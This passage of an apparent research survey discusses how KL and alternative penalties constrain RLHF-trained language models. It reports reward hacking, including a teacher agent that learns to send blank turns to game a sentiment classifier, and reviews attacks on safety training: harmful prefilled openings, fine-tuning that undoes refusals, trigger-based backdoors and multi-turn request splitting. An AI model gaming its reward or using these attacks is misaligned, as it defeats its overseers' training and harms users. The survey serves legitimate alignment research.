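One of the paper's examples shows how small changes in wording can matter. A user asks which fair is the largest in Massachusetts, and the policy's response begins "The largest fairs in Massachusetts include". At the token "fairs", the KL penalty is large and the Wasserstein penalty is small. Na and colleagues count this as a success because the two models favour related words. But the user asked for one fair, and the plural commits the response to a list. At a later token, where the policy has moved probability to unrelated words, the Wasserstein penalty is large, as intended.

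Na and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein-trained models were more "semantically coherent", in the sense that their ten most likely next tokens lay closer together in embedding space than those of the KL-trained models. This is weak evidence about meaning, because the training itself penalised distance in embedding space.

### What the win rates measure

The main results are GPT-4o's judgements of response quality. For each pair of models, Na and colleagues sampled 50 prompts, generated responses from both models and asked GPT-4o which was better, then repeated this five times. Gemma-2B trained with the Wasserstein penalty beat the KL version in 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. The advantage was smaller for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue (56.0%) and Gemma-7B on summaries (53.2%). With about 250 comparisons per pair, the standard error is around 3 percentage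 points, so the Gemma-7B result is compatible with no difference.

GPT-4o judged the dialogue responses on helpfulness, and the summaries on relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency with the original post. None of these criteria measures whether a response keeps the reference model's position. In one published comparison, a user who was adopted asks for a letter to their biological mother. The KL-trained model gives advice on writing one, and the Wasserstein-trained model writes it. GPT-4o preferred the letter, which shows that it was more useful but not which response was closer to what the reference model would have done.

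The gains may also have causes other than similarity between words. A more lenient penalty gives the model more freedom to increase its reward, although Na and colleagues tuned β separately for each method. Some divergences that ignore embeddings also beat reverse KL. Forward KL, for example, won 56.4% of dialogue comparisons against reverse KL. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the model trained with reverse KL scored 4.00, one trained with an alpha-divergence (another measure based only on probabilities) scored 4.26, and the Wasserstein model scored 4.27. The Wasserstein penalty was still the best method on both main tasks, and much better than forward KL on summaries.

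Embeddings from a larger model might help more if the improvement came from richer information about meaning. Na and colleagues tried this by training Gemma-2B with distances between the embeddings of Gemma-7B, which shares its vocabulary. The win rate over KL on summaries fell from 60.8% to 55.6%. They suggest that a policy works best with the geometry of its own embeddings.

### Opposites can lie close together

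Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. People write "I agree with the proposal" and "I disagree with the proposal" in much the same discussions, so a model that learns from context may give the two verbs similar vectors. The Wasserstein penalty for replacing "agree" with "disagree" would then be small, even though the change reverses the stance.

Two studies found that words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of antonyms in several sets of embeddings, including the static (context-free) token embeddings of BERT, an older language model. The distributions of cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, looked much alike for synonyms and antonyms. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster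 Geometry* (Korun, 2026) examined the static embeddings of 11 models and found cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 for antonyms in the same cluster and 0.40 to 0.50 for antonyms in different clusters. The average over all pairs of tokens was about 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.42 in BERT. Many antonyms are therefore closer together than a typical pair of tokens.

Language models represent the difference between synonyms and antonyms, but cosine similarity does not reliably reveal it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) measured the cosine similarity of 1,000 synonym pairs and 1,000 antonym pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Pythia's embeddings separated the two kinds of pair modestly, but its later layers did not, and similarity was a poor guide in the larger models too. However, a linear classifier trained on Llama's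 internal activations recognised antonym pairs with up to 98% accuracy.

The penalty would plausibly be too lenient on reversed stances, because it depends on the kind of distance that these studies found uninformative about opposition. This is an inference, since none of the studies measured the distance between "agree" and "disagree" in Gemma or examined how a Wasserstein penalty affects stances.

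A developer could try to correct the distances. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) made antonyms easier to tell from synonyms by adding information about opposites to the training of word vectors (*Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*). The Wasserstein method accepts any table of distances, so a developer could use vectors like these or increase the distance between known opposites. Such a table would still compare tokens one pair at a time, so it would not reflect that "would hardly help" and "would hurt" make similar claims.

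### A penalty in the reward model's latent space

Another approach is to compare whole responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) place the penalty inside their reward model, InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, a point in its latent space, and computes the reward from that vector. Training encourages the vector to predict which responses people prefer and to carry as little other information as possible.

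Before reinforcement learning starts, Miao and colleagues collect responses from the SFT model and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their vectors. During training they penalise each new response, with vector s, by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean:

$$d(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This is a distance measured in units of the usual variation, so a departure counts for more in a direction where SFT responses rarely differ. The method does not penalise individual tokens, and it leaves the policy's own hidden activations free to change, unlike methods that penalise those activations directly.

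Miao and colleagues chose this distance after finding that responses which exploit the reward model appear as outliers in InfoRM's latent space. They used GPT-4 to identify such responses by their heavy repetition, refusal of harmless requests, or content irrelevant to the question. The pattern held for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers were often normal responses, so the method depends on InfoRM's compression.

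They then trained policies with InfoRM as the reward model and either the latent penalty or a KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies. The table gives the latent penalty's results against the KL penalty on two sets of test prompts from Anthropic.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts (win / tie / lose, %) | Harmlessness prompts (win / tie / lose, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
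| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |

The latent penalty did clearly better on helpfulness and slightly better on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the penalty letting the policy explore different wordings. In tests on Llama2-7B, it also shortened responses. Reinforcement learning often makes responses longer without improving them.

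This penalty follows meaning better than KL does in one respect. The latent distance picks up refusals of harmless requests, which differ from answers in what they do, whatever their wording. But Miao and colleagues did not measure stances or values, or test whether latent distance follows similarity of meaning in general. The compression is a reason to doubt that it does, because if the people who compared responses had no consistent preference between "help" and "hurt", InfoRM's training would treat the difference as irrelevant and tend to discard it.

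The penalty also compares each response with the SFT model's responses as a group, not with its answer to the same question. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 when a response agrees with the user and 0 when it disagrees, and the SFT model agrees 40% of the time. The mean is then 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so on that number alone, an agreeing response is 1.22 units from the mean and a disagreeing one is 0.82. At a penalty weight of 0.1, which worked best in the tests on Llama2-7B, the penalty for agreeing is only 0.04 higher than for disagreeing. This difference stays the same however often the policy agrees, so if agreement earns even 0.05 more reward, the best policy agrees every time. Under KL, the marginal penalty for agreeing more often rises as disagreement disappears.

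## A teaching agent with a fixed divergence budget

The Wasserstein and latent penalties change how training measures distance. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead studied how a policy uses the distance it is allowed. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, they gave a language model a fixed budget of reverse KL for a whole conversation. The model used much of the budget in its first few turns to switch to a different behaviour, which the reference model assigned high probability after the switch.

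### The set-up

The agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model trained only to predict text, writes the student's lines and also serves as the agent's reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends at 256 tokens, and PPO trains the agent to maximise its total reward. A kind or helpful teacher would probably raise the score, but nobody would want a teacher to maximise it regardless of the consequences.

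Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a fixed weight. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, and weights high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built the limit into the policy. At each token, the agent's network outputs a change to Mixtral's probabilities and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. Software then mixes the changed distribution with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gives that much divergence. It samples a token from the mixture and deducts the token's log-ratio from the budget. The agent can spread its divergence evenly or concentrate it on a few tokens.

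They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Over 256 tokens, the budgets average 0.08 and 0.04 nats per token.

### What the agents learned

The 20-nat agents, acting as teachers, learned to send blank turns. The student tends to reply with a blank turn too, and DistilBERT scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. A cheerful reply would score higher, but blank turns use so few tokens that many more fit into an episode. With invented numbers, a 240-token episode could hold six friendly exchanges of 40 tokens at 0.9 each, for a total of 5.4, or thirty blank exchanges of 8 tokens at 0.5 each, for a total of 15. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit even more turns into an episode.

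A blank turn is improbable at the start of the conversation, so the first few use a lot of the budget. After several blank turns, Mixtral considers another one very likely. Suppose it gives a blank turn a probability of 1% at first, 30% after one, 80% after two and 97% from then on. An agent that stays silent for 30 turns has a total divergence of about 6.9 nats, of which 4.6 come from the first turn. If the probability stayed at 1% throughout, the total would be 138 nats.

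A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to make the spacing change or ensure that every turn was blank. They still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, and they succeeded part of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first-named model, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
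|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

This changes the meaning of a response, in the sense of what the response does. In one transcript, a student writes "I didn't want to bother you", and a teacher who doesn't reply to that treats the student differently from one who does.

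### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the share of blank turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Switching to silence takes the same amount of divergence however long the conversation is, and more of a long conversation comes after the switch. The 20-nat agents at 512 tokens left a larger share of their turns blank than the 10-nat agents at 256 tokens, even though both had the same average divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence.

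Some training methods do set a total divergence budget. *ARES* (2025), a paper on how long a model should reason before it answers, treats the KL penalty as such a budget. A controller keeps a moving average of the measured divergence and adjusts the penalty weight until the average reaches its target. The target applies to the average over all prompts, so a single conversation can still exceed it.

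Other systems divide the divergence by the length of the response, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This weakens the protection against a single early switch. The 6.9 nats in the example above average 0.027 per token over 256 tokens, but only 0.003 over 2,048. The guide's reason for adjusting the total is that a rare word may consist of several tokens and so incur a larger penalty than a common word. That effect should usually be small, because the first token of a word largely determines the rest, as the guide also notes, and two models that both give a token a probability near 1 diverge very little on it.

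### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A base model imitates the people who wrote its training text. A developer who uses it as a reference hopes to keep the policy close to how those people would behave, but keeping the policy close to the base model does not ensure this, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that inequality guarantees that two places each within a mile of a station are at most two miles apart. With KL divergence, the policy can be close to the base model, and the base model close to the people, while the policy is far from the people.

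Suppose real teachers never walk out on a student, but an imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The teachers' divergence from the imitator is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the teachers, because the policy sometimes walks out and they never do. A policy that walks out every time is only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

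Ordinary training leaves gaps of this kind because it minimises the forward KL divergence from the people to the model, which barely rises when the model gives slightly too much probability to something nobody does. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that excess.

Cohen and colleagues think this happened with the silent teacher. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy make a behaviour certain only if the reference model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. They find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in a training set would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to such remarks. They are guessing about the data, though. Web text also contains blank forms and templates, and Mixtral may have learned from those that one empty label often follows another.

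### Why more training data does not close the gap

The paper's main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Weight then shifts towards the programs that predict well.

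For any program that predicts people's actions and any event E that has not happened yet, a second program can copy the first until E happens and then pursue the reward. The second program needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward, aim for a near-maximal total and plan. If this code takes Δ bits, the second program's starting weight is 2^−Δ times that of the first. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot have changed the ratio between their weights.

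Every program in the mixture has a partner like this. When E first happens, the partners together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict that the next actions will pursue the reward. For any sequence of actions a, the predictor ξ and the reward-seeking policy π therefore satisfy

$$\xi(a)\ \ge\ 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\log 2$$

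(The limit stated in the paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, so it is looser than the proof supports.) If the extra code took 30 bits, the policy could pursue the reward for the rest of its existence with a total divergence of at most 21 nats. This holds even if the people whose actions trained the predictor would never behave that way. The policy can also imitate the predictor until E happens without using any of its budget.

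More data helps only by making the remaining new events harder to describe, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the passage of time, since a very short program can recognise even a step as distant as number 2^1000. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that enormous datasets do not contain.

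Replacing KL with another measure can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, which is the Wasserstein distance when all tokens are equally far apart. If total variation is capped, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the reference model perfectly matches the people it imitates. Like the Wasserstein penalty, total variation depends little on how improbable an action was under the reference model. KL at least rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability.

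### Objections

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real network may predict quite differently. Cohen and colleagues answer that the method formalises extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, predictors that come closer to it may also fail. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

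The size of Δ is a more practical difficulty. Cohen and colleagues describe the code for planning and updating as small, but even a compact version could take hundreds of bits. At 500 bits, the theorem's limit would be 347 nats, so the theorem would not show that a 20-nat budget fails. A cap of 0.01 nats per token, however, would allow a total of 347 nats after about 35,000 tokens, which an agent could reach on a long task.

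The experiment tests only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can use a small divergence to steer a base model into a simple behaviour that the model then continues. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. The experiment also gave the agents no new event to wait for.

The experiment was small, with one base model, one opening transcript and six agents in the final results. Discarding the agent that earned little reward was reasonable for a study of strong optimisation, but it removed the agent least likely to have exploited the classifier. The reward was also crude, and blank turns would probably have been a poor strategy if the agent had received the average score per reply instead of the total. But the penalty is meant to protect against such mistakes in the reward.

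The reference model is another reason for caution. RLHF usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to answer users and probably gives a blank reply a much lower starting probability than a base model does. The agent could then stay silent less often within the same budget. Cohen and colleagues also wrote that all leading language models were KL-regularised, which is no longer true because several recipes omit the penalty.

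A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggested that the penalty acts mostly sentence by sentence, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to exploit the reward. In a discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels fool a classifier. The reader proposed adding a KL penalty on high-level summaries of the text, so that a response has to look normal both token by token and as a whole. This would address meaning more directly than a token penalty does, but it would need a separate weight. The divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts, for the same reason that a divergence in stances cannot, so at equal weight the new term would at most double the penalty.

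### A reference that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person it imitates for help.

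The method ranks candidate models of the person by weight, which reflects how well the data support each one. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% and α = 0.1, it keeps the first two. The pessimistic reference gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. If one model of a teacher assigns 100% probability to replying, and the other assigns 95% to replying and 5% to silence, the reference assigns 95% to replying and zero to silence. The other 5% is the probability of asking for help.

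This avoids the problem that divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If one of the remaining models describes the person exactly, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so keeping the policy within 10 nats of the reference also keeps it within 10 nats of the person. If the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes, its divergence from the reference is infinite.

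The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight. When the candidates include every possible program, that weight can be tiny. The method then has to keep very many models, and the more it keeps, the more often they disagree.

In the extreme case, the reference gives every action a probability of zero and the policy cannot act. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the policy send a request to a person instead of choosing an action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer. However, a probability of one over the square root of the step number would satisfy this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

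Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the reference. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method would also hold back useful behaviour. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The pessimistic reference also doesn't separate meaning from wording. If the models disagreed about an unusual phrasing of an ordinary answer, it would withhold probability from that phrasing too.

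### Later work on pessimism

Later work has applied pessimism to other parts of the system. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it stops overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This suggests that a better reward model can partly replace the penalty.

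*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts the pessimism into the agent's beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that they could fall to a large negative value, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause a given event, such as a catastrophe, if L is large enough for the event's complexity. The required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event. Their agent is not computable either, and they report no experiments. The method also blocks harmless novelty along with dangerous novelty.

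*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that runs on existing models. It draws a response from one of several models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe response is at most the number of attempts times the average risk of the safest models. In a test on 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its images. The method returned none of those images, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four.

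For a yes-or-no decision, overlap is the same as agreement, but long text is harder. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. For example, two models might both always answer that closing the street would help shops, each with ten equally likely phrasings. If they shared only one phrasing, their overlap would be 10%, even though they always make the same claim.

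## Which tokens change during fine-tuning

The silent teacher used much of its divergence budget in its first few turns. Several groups have checked whether divergence is similarly concentrated in ordinary fine-tuned models by comparing two models' probabilities at every position of the same text. Fine-tuning often leaves most positions almost unchanged. Many of the tokens that do change seem stylistic, but a few of them determine what the rest of the response does.

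### Stylistic tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with assistants fine-tuned from them. An assistant answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction and answer so far, and checked where it ranked the assistant's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

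For Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. The shifted share was below 8% in all three pairs of models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters. The tokens that shifted most often included "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", while factual content mostly fell at unshifted positions. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the breed name "Chihuahua" and much of the detail about the dog's weight and length. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the answer fluently by itself. The KL divergence between the models also fell as responses went on.

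Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. They also tested base models without fine-tuning, using a prompt with three example answers. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat some fine-tuned ones. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* later found that this prompting method did worse than instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models.

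These results are weaker evidence about meaning than about knowledge. If the reference model ranks "help" first and "hurt" second, a policy that switches to "hurt" reverses the stance, but the ranking method would count the position as marginal. The list of stylistic tokens also includes "cannot" and "sorry", which often begin a refusal, and refusing a request differs in meaning from fulfilling it. Finally, the base model was always given what the assistant had already written, so its agreement later in a response partly reflects an opening it might never have produced.

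Two of the three assistants came from supervised fine-tuning, whose ordinary loss has no KL term, so the small share of shifted tokens is not evidence that a penalty was working.

### How an opening decides a response

A few tokens can matter a lot in refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the instruction-tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

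The researchers then wrote such openings for the base models, which had no safety training, and had the models continue from them. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. "I apologize" alone reduced them to about 14% for both. Web text presumably contains many refusals, and few of the writers then do what they refused to do.

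An opening could also lead a model to produce harmful content. The chat version of Llama 2 did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between each assistant and its base model on harmful answers written by another model. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. The assistants had learned to avoid starting such answers, but once an answer had started, their predictions were close to those of the base model.

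In reinforcement learning, neither the reward nor the KL penalty does much to change this. Both depend on responses that the policy writes, and a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer. How safely it would behave there hardly affects the objective. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because people don't write example responses that begin with a harmful answer and then refuse.

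Shallow training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The divergence from the original chat model was again largest at the first few tokens.

### A constraint weighted by position

If the opening matters most, a developer can restrict changes there and allow more freedom later. Qi and colleagues did this by replacing the ordinary SFT loss with

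$$\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\!\left(1+\rho_t^{-\beta_t}\right),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is a token in the training example, ρ_t is how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, and each position has its own weight β_t. The reference is the aligned model from which fine-tuning starts. The gradient of this loss at each token is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

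$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Training starts with ρ_t = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training begins as ordinary fine-tuning would. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its multiplier is 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four and 0.89 if it comes later. Training can therefore keep changing the later tokens long after it has almost stopped changing the second to fifth.

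Unlike the usual KL penalty, this loss only weakens the training examples' effect on a token's probability and never pulls that probability back towards the reference model. But Qi and colleagues show that the same loss can be derived from a reinforcement-learning objective with a separate KL weight at each position.

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after constrained fine-tuning. The first three datasets were attacks, and the last three were ordinary tasks. In the backdoor attack, the model learns to respond harmfully only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt.

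| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 chat (before / ordinary / constrained) | Gemma 1.1 (before / ordinary / constrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 / 88.9 / 4.6 | 1.8 / 81.6 / 1.9 |
| Examples of an "obedient" identity | 0 / 79.5 / 8.1 | 0 / 83.6 / 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 / 90.9 / 10.9 | 1.8 / 82.3 / 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 / 23.4 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 2.0 / 2.4 |
| Database queries | 1.5 / 15.4 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 2.8 / 2.4 |
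| School mathematics | 1.5 / 3.3 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 2.9 / 1.7 |

The constraint preserved most refusals, and the models still learned the ordinary tasks. The constraint lowered Llama 2's performance most on school mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The difference was below two points on the other tasks.

This is good evidence that restricting a few tokens can preserve a model's behavior. The restriction worked because the researchers knew which tokens to restrict, since refusals nearly always start at the first token. But a model's view on closing the main street might not appear until the third paragraph, and restricting the first five tokens would do little to protect that view. The tests also measured only whether the models refused harmful instructions, so they don't show what happened to other opinions or values.

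### Why later tokens change so little

Safety training uses complete refusals as example responses, so the loss covers every token, but the changes still concentrate at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because a base model given the start of a refusal already predicts the rest, and therefore has little to learn from the later tokens.

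A network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The SFT loss pushes up the score of an example token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.95 if the model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.05 as an opening, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for both SFT and DPO. If the base model gives every later token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most a constant times the square root of 2ε.

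Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, well short of the near-certainty the theorem assumes. They acknowledge this but argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do.

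When a token's probability is 0.5, a single example still pushes its score half as hard as it could. The explanation can still hold if the pushes from different examples cancel, though the theorem does not cover this case. Suppose half of the example refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. The examples push in opposite directions, and the average gradient is zero. The later part of a refusal would then stay almost unchanged because the base model's probabilities already match the examples, even though no single word has a probability near 1.

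On this account, the concentration doesn't depend on a KL penalty, because ordinary SFT produces it too.

### Moving the divergence

Fine-tuning can also change a model's predictions later in a response. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer after up to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on these, along with its own responses to harmless instructions to preserve how it answered those. This substantially increased its divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model produced harmful responses 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before. The larger divergence accompanied more reliable refusals, and the model's score for general helpfulness fell by only about two points.

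*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses per-token KL divergence as the training signal. A frozen copy of the model gets a prompt that encourages it to refuse harmful requests. The model being trained writes its own responses without that prompt, and training reduces the divergence between its predictions and the frozen copy's at each token. This moves the model towards a new behaviour with the same calculation that a KL penalty uses to keep it from changing.

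On 500 harmful requests to a small Qwen model, the divergence between the prompted copy and the original peaked within the first 10 response tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially high at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", at "Title", and at the asterisks that mark bold text. In a response to a harmful request, a bold title is often the first sign that the model has begun to comply, while the same asterisks in a recipe would only be formatting. A fixed list of stylistic tokens therefore can't separate style from meaning.

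Another method puts the decision to comply or refuse on its own line. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues had a model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line containing "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply. They trained it by reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In one version, the reward depended on whether the word on the decision line was correct for that conversation.

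Ma and colleagues measured the divergence between the trained model and the untrained one when both used the same format. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared during the reply. Training had changed how the model reached its decision much more than how it wrote the reply.

In that version, Llama 3.1's average rate of safe responses across five multi-turn tests rose from 66.3% with the format alone to 90.4% after training. Qwen3's rose from 71.8% to 93.4%. The models also refused more harmless requests. On one set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals rose from 8.0% to 20.4%. When the researchers removed the decision line and kept the assessment, safety fell in every test. Forcing the decision line to read "REFUSE" produced a safe reply every time, even before training.

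A penalty on meaning would be easier to design if the model stated its decision on a line before its reply. A developer could put a high KL weight on the words "COMPLY" and "REFUSE" and a low one on the reply, much as Qi and colleagues put a high weight on the first five tokens. The line could also say "support", "neutral" or "oppose" before an answer about the main street. Developers would need to check that the reply still followed the label, because the penalty would protect the stance only while it did.

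### How much of the divergence concerns safety

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted the tokens with high divergence by function. They too compared a reasoning model with and without a prompt encouraging refusal, so their figures describe the effect of a prompt, not of fine-tuning. About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total divergence. For each of these tokens, the researchers paired the model's most likely word without the prompt with its most likely word under the prompt, then assigned the pair to one of six classes.

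Three classes concern safety. A pivot token turns the response from doing the task towards refusing, as when the original's first choice is "The" and the prompted copy's is "But". An intent token marks a move from doing the task to examining it, as when "make" becomes "check". A risk token is a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous". The other three classes are function words and punctuation; positions where both copies prefer the same word but with different confidence; and everything else.

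The safety classes made up 29.0% of the high-divergence tokens and 48.3% of the divergence in that group, so a safety token diverged about 2.3 times as much as one of the others, on average. Across whole responses during training, however, the safety classes made up only about 1.5% of tokens and 7.3% of the divergence. More than nine-tenths of the total came from tokens that the researchers considered irrelevant to safety, so a penalty on that total would mostly penalise changes in wording.

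Liu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to match the prompted copy on one class at a time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the Qwen model handled safely, averaged over four tests. Before this training, it scored 54.4%.

| Tokens used for training | Tokens per response | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 653.7 | 83.5% |
| Same word, different confidence | 115.2 | 79.3% |
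| Function words | 1.8 | 75.6% |
| Other neutral words | 7.1 | 79.1% |
| Pivot | 0.3 | 78.0% |
| Intent | 0.5 | 89.3% |
| Risk | 1.1 | 83.9% |

Training only on intent tokens worked better than training on all tokens, even though responses contained fewer than one intent token on average. Part of the advantage may come from the method's loss, which averages over the selected tokens, so a single token can get as much weight as a whole response otherwise would.

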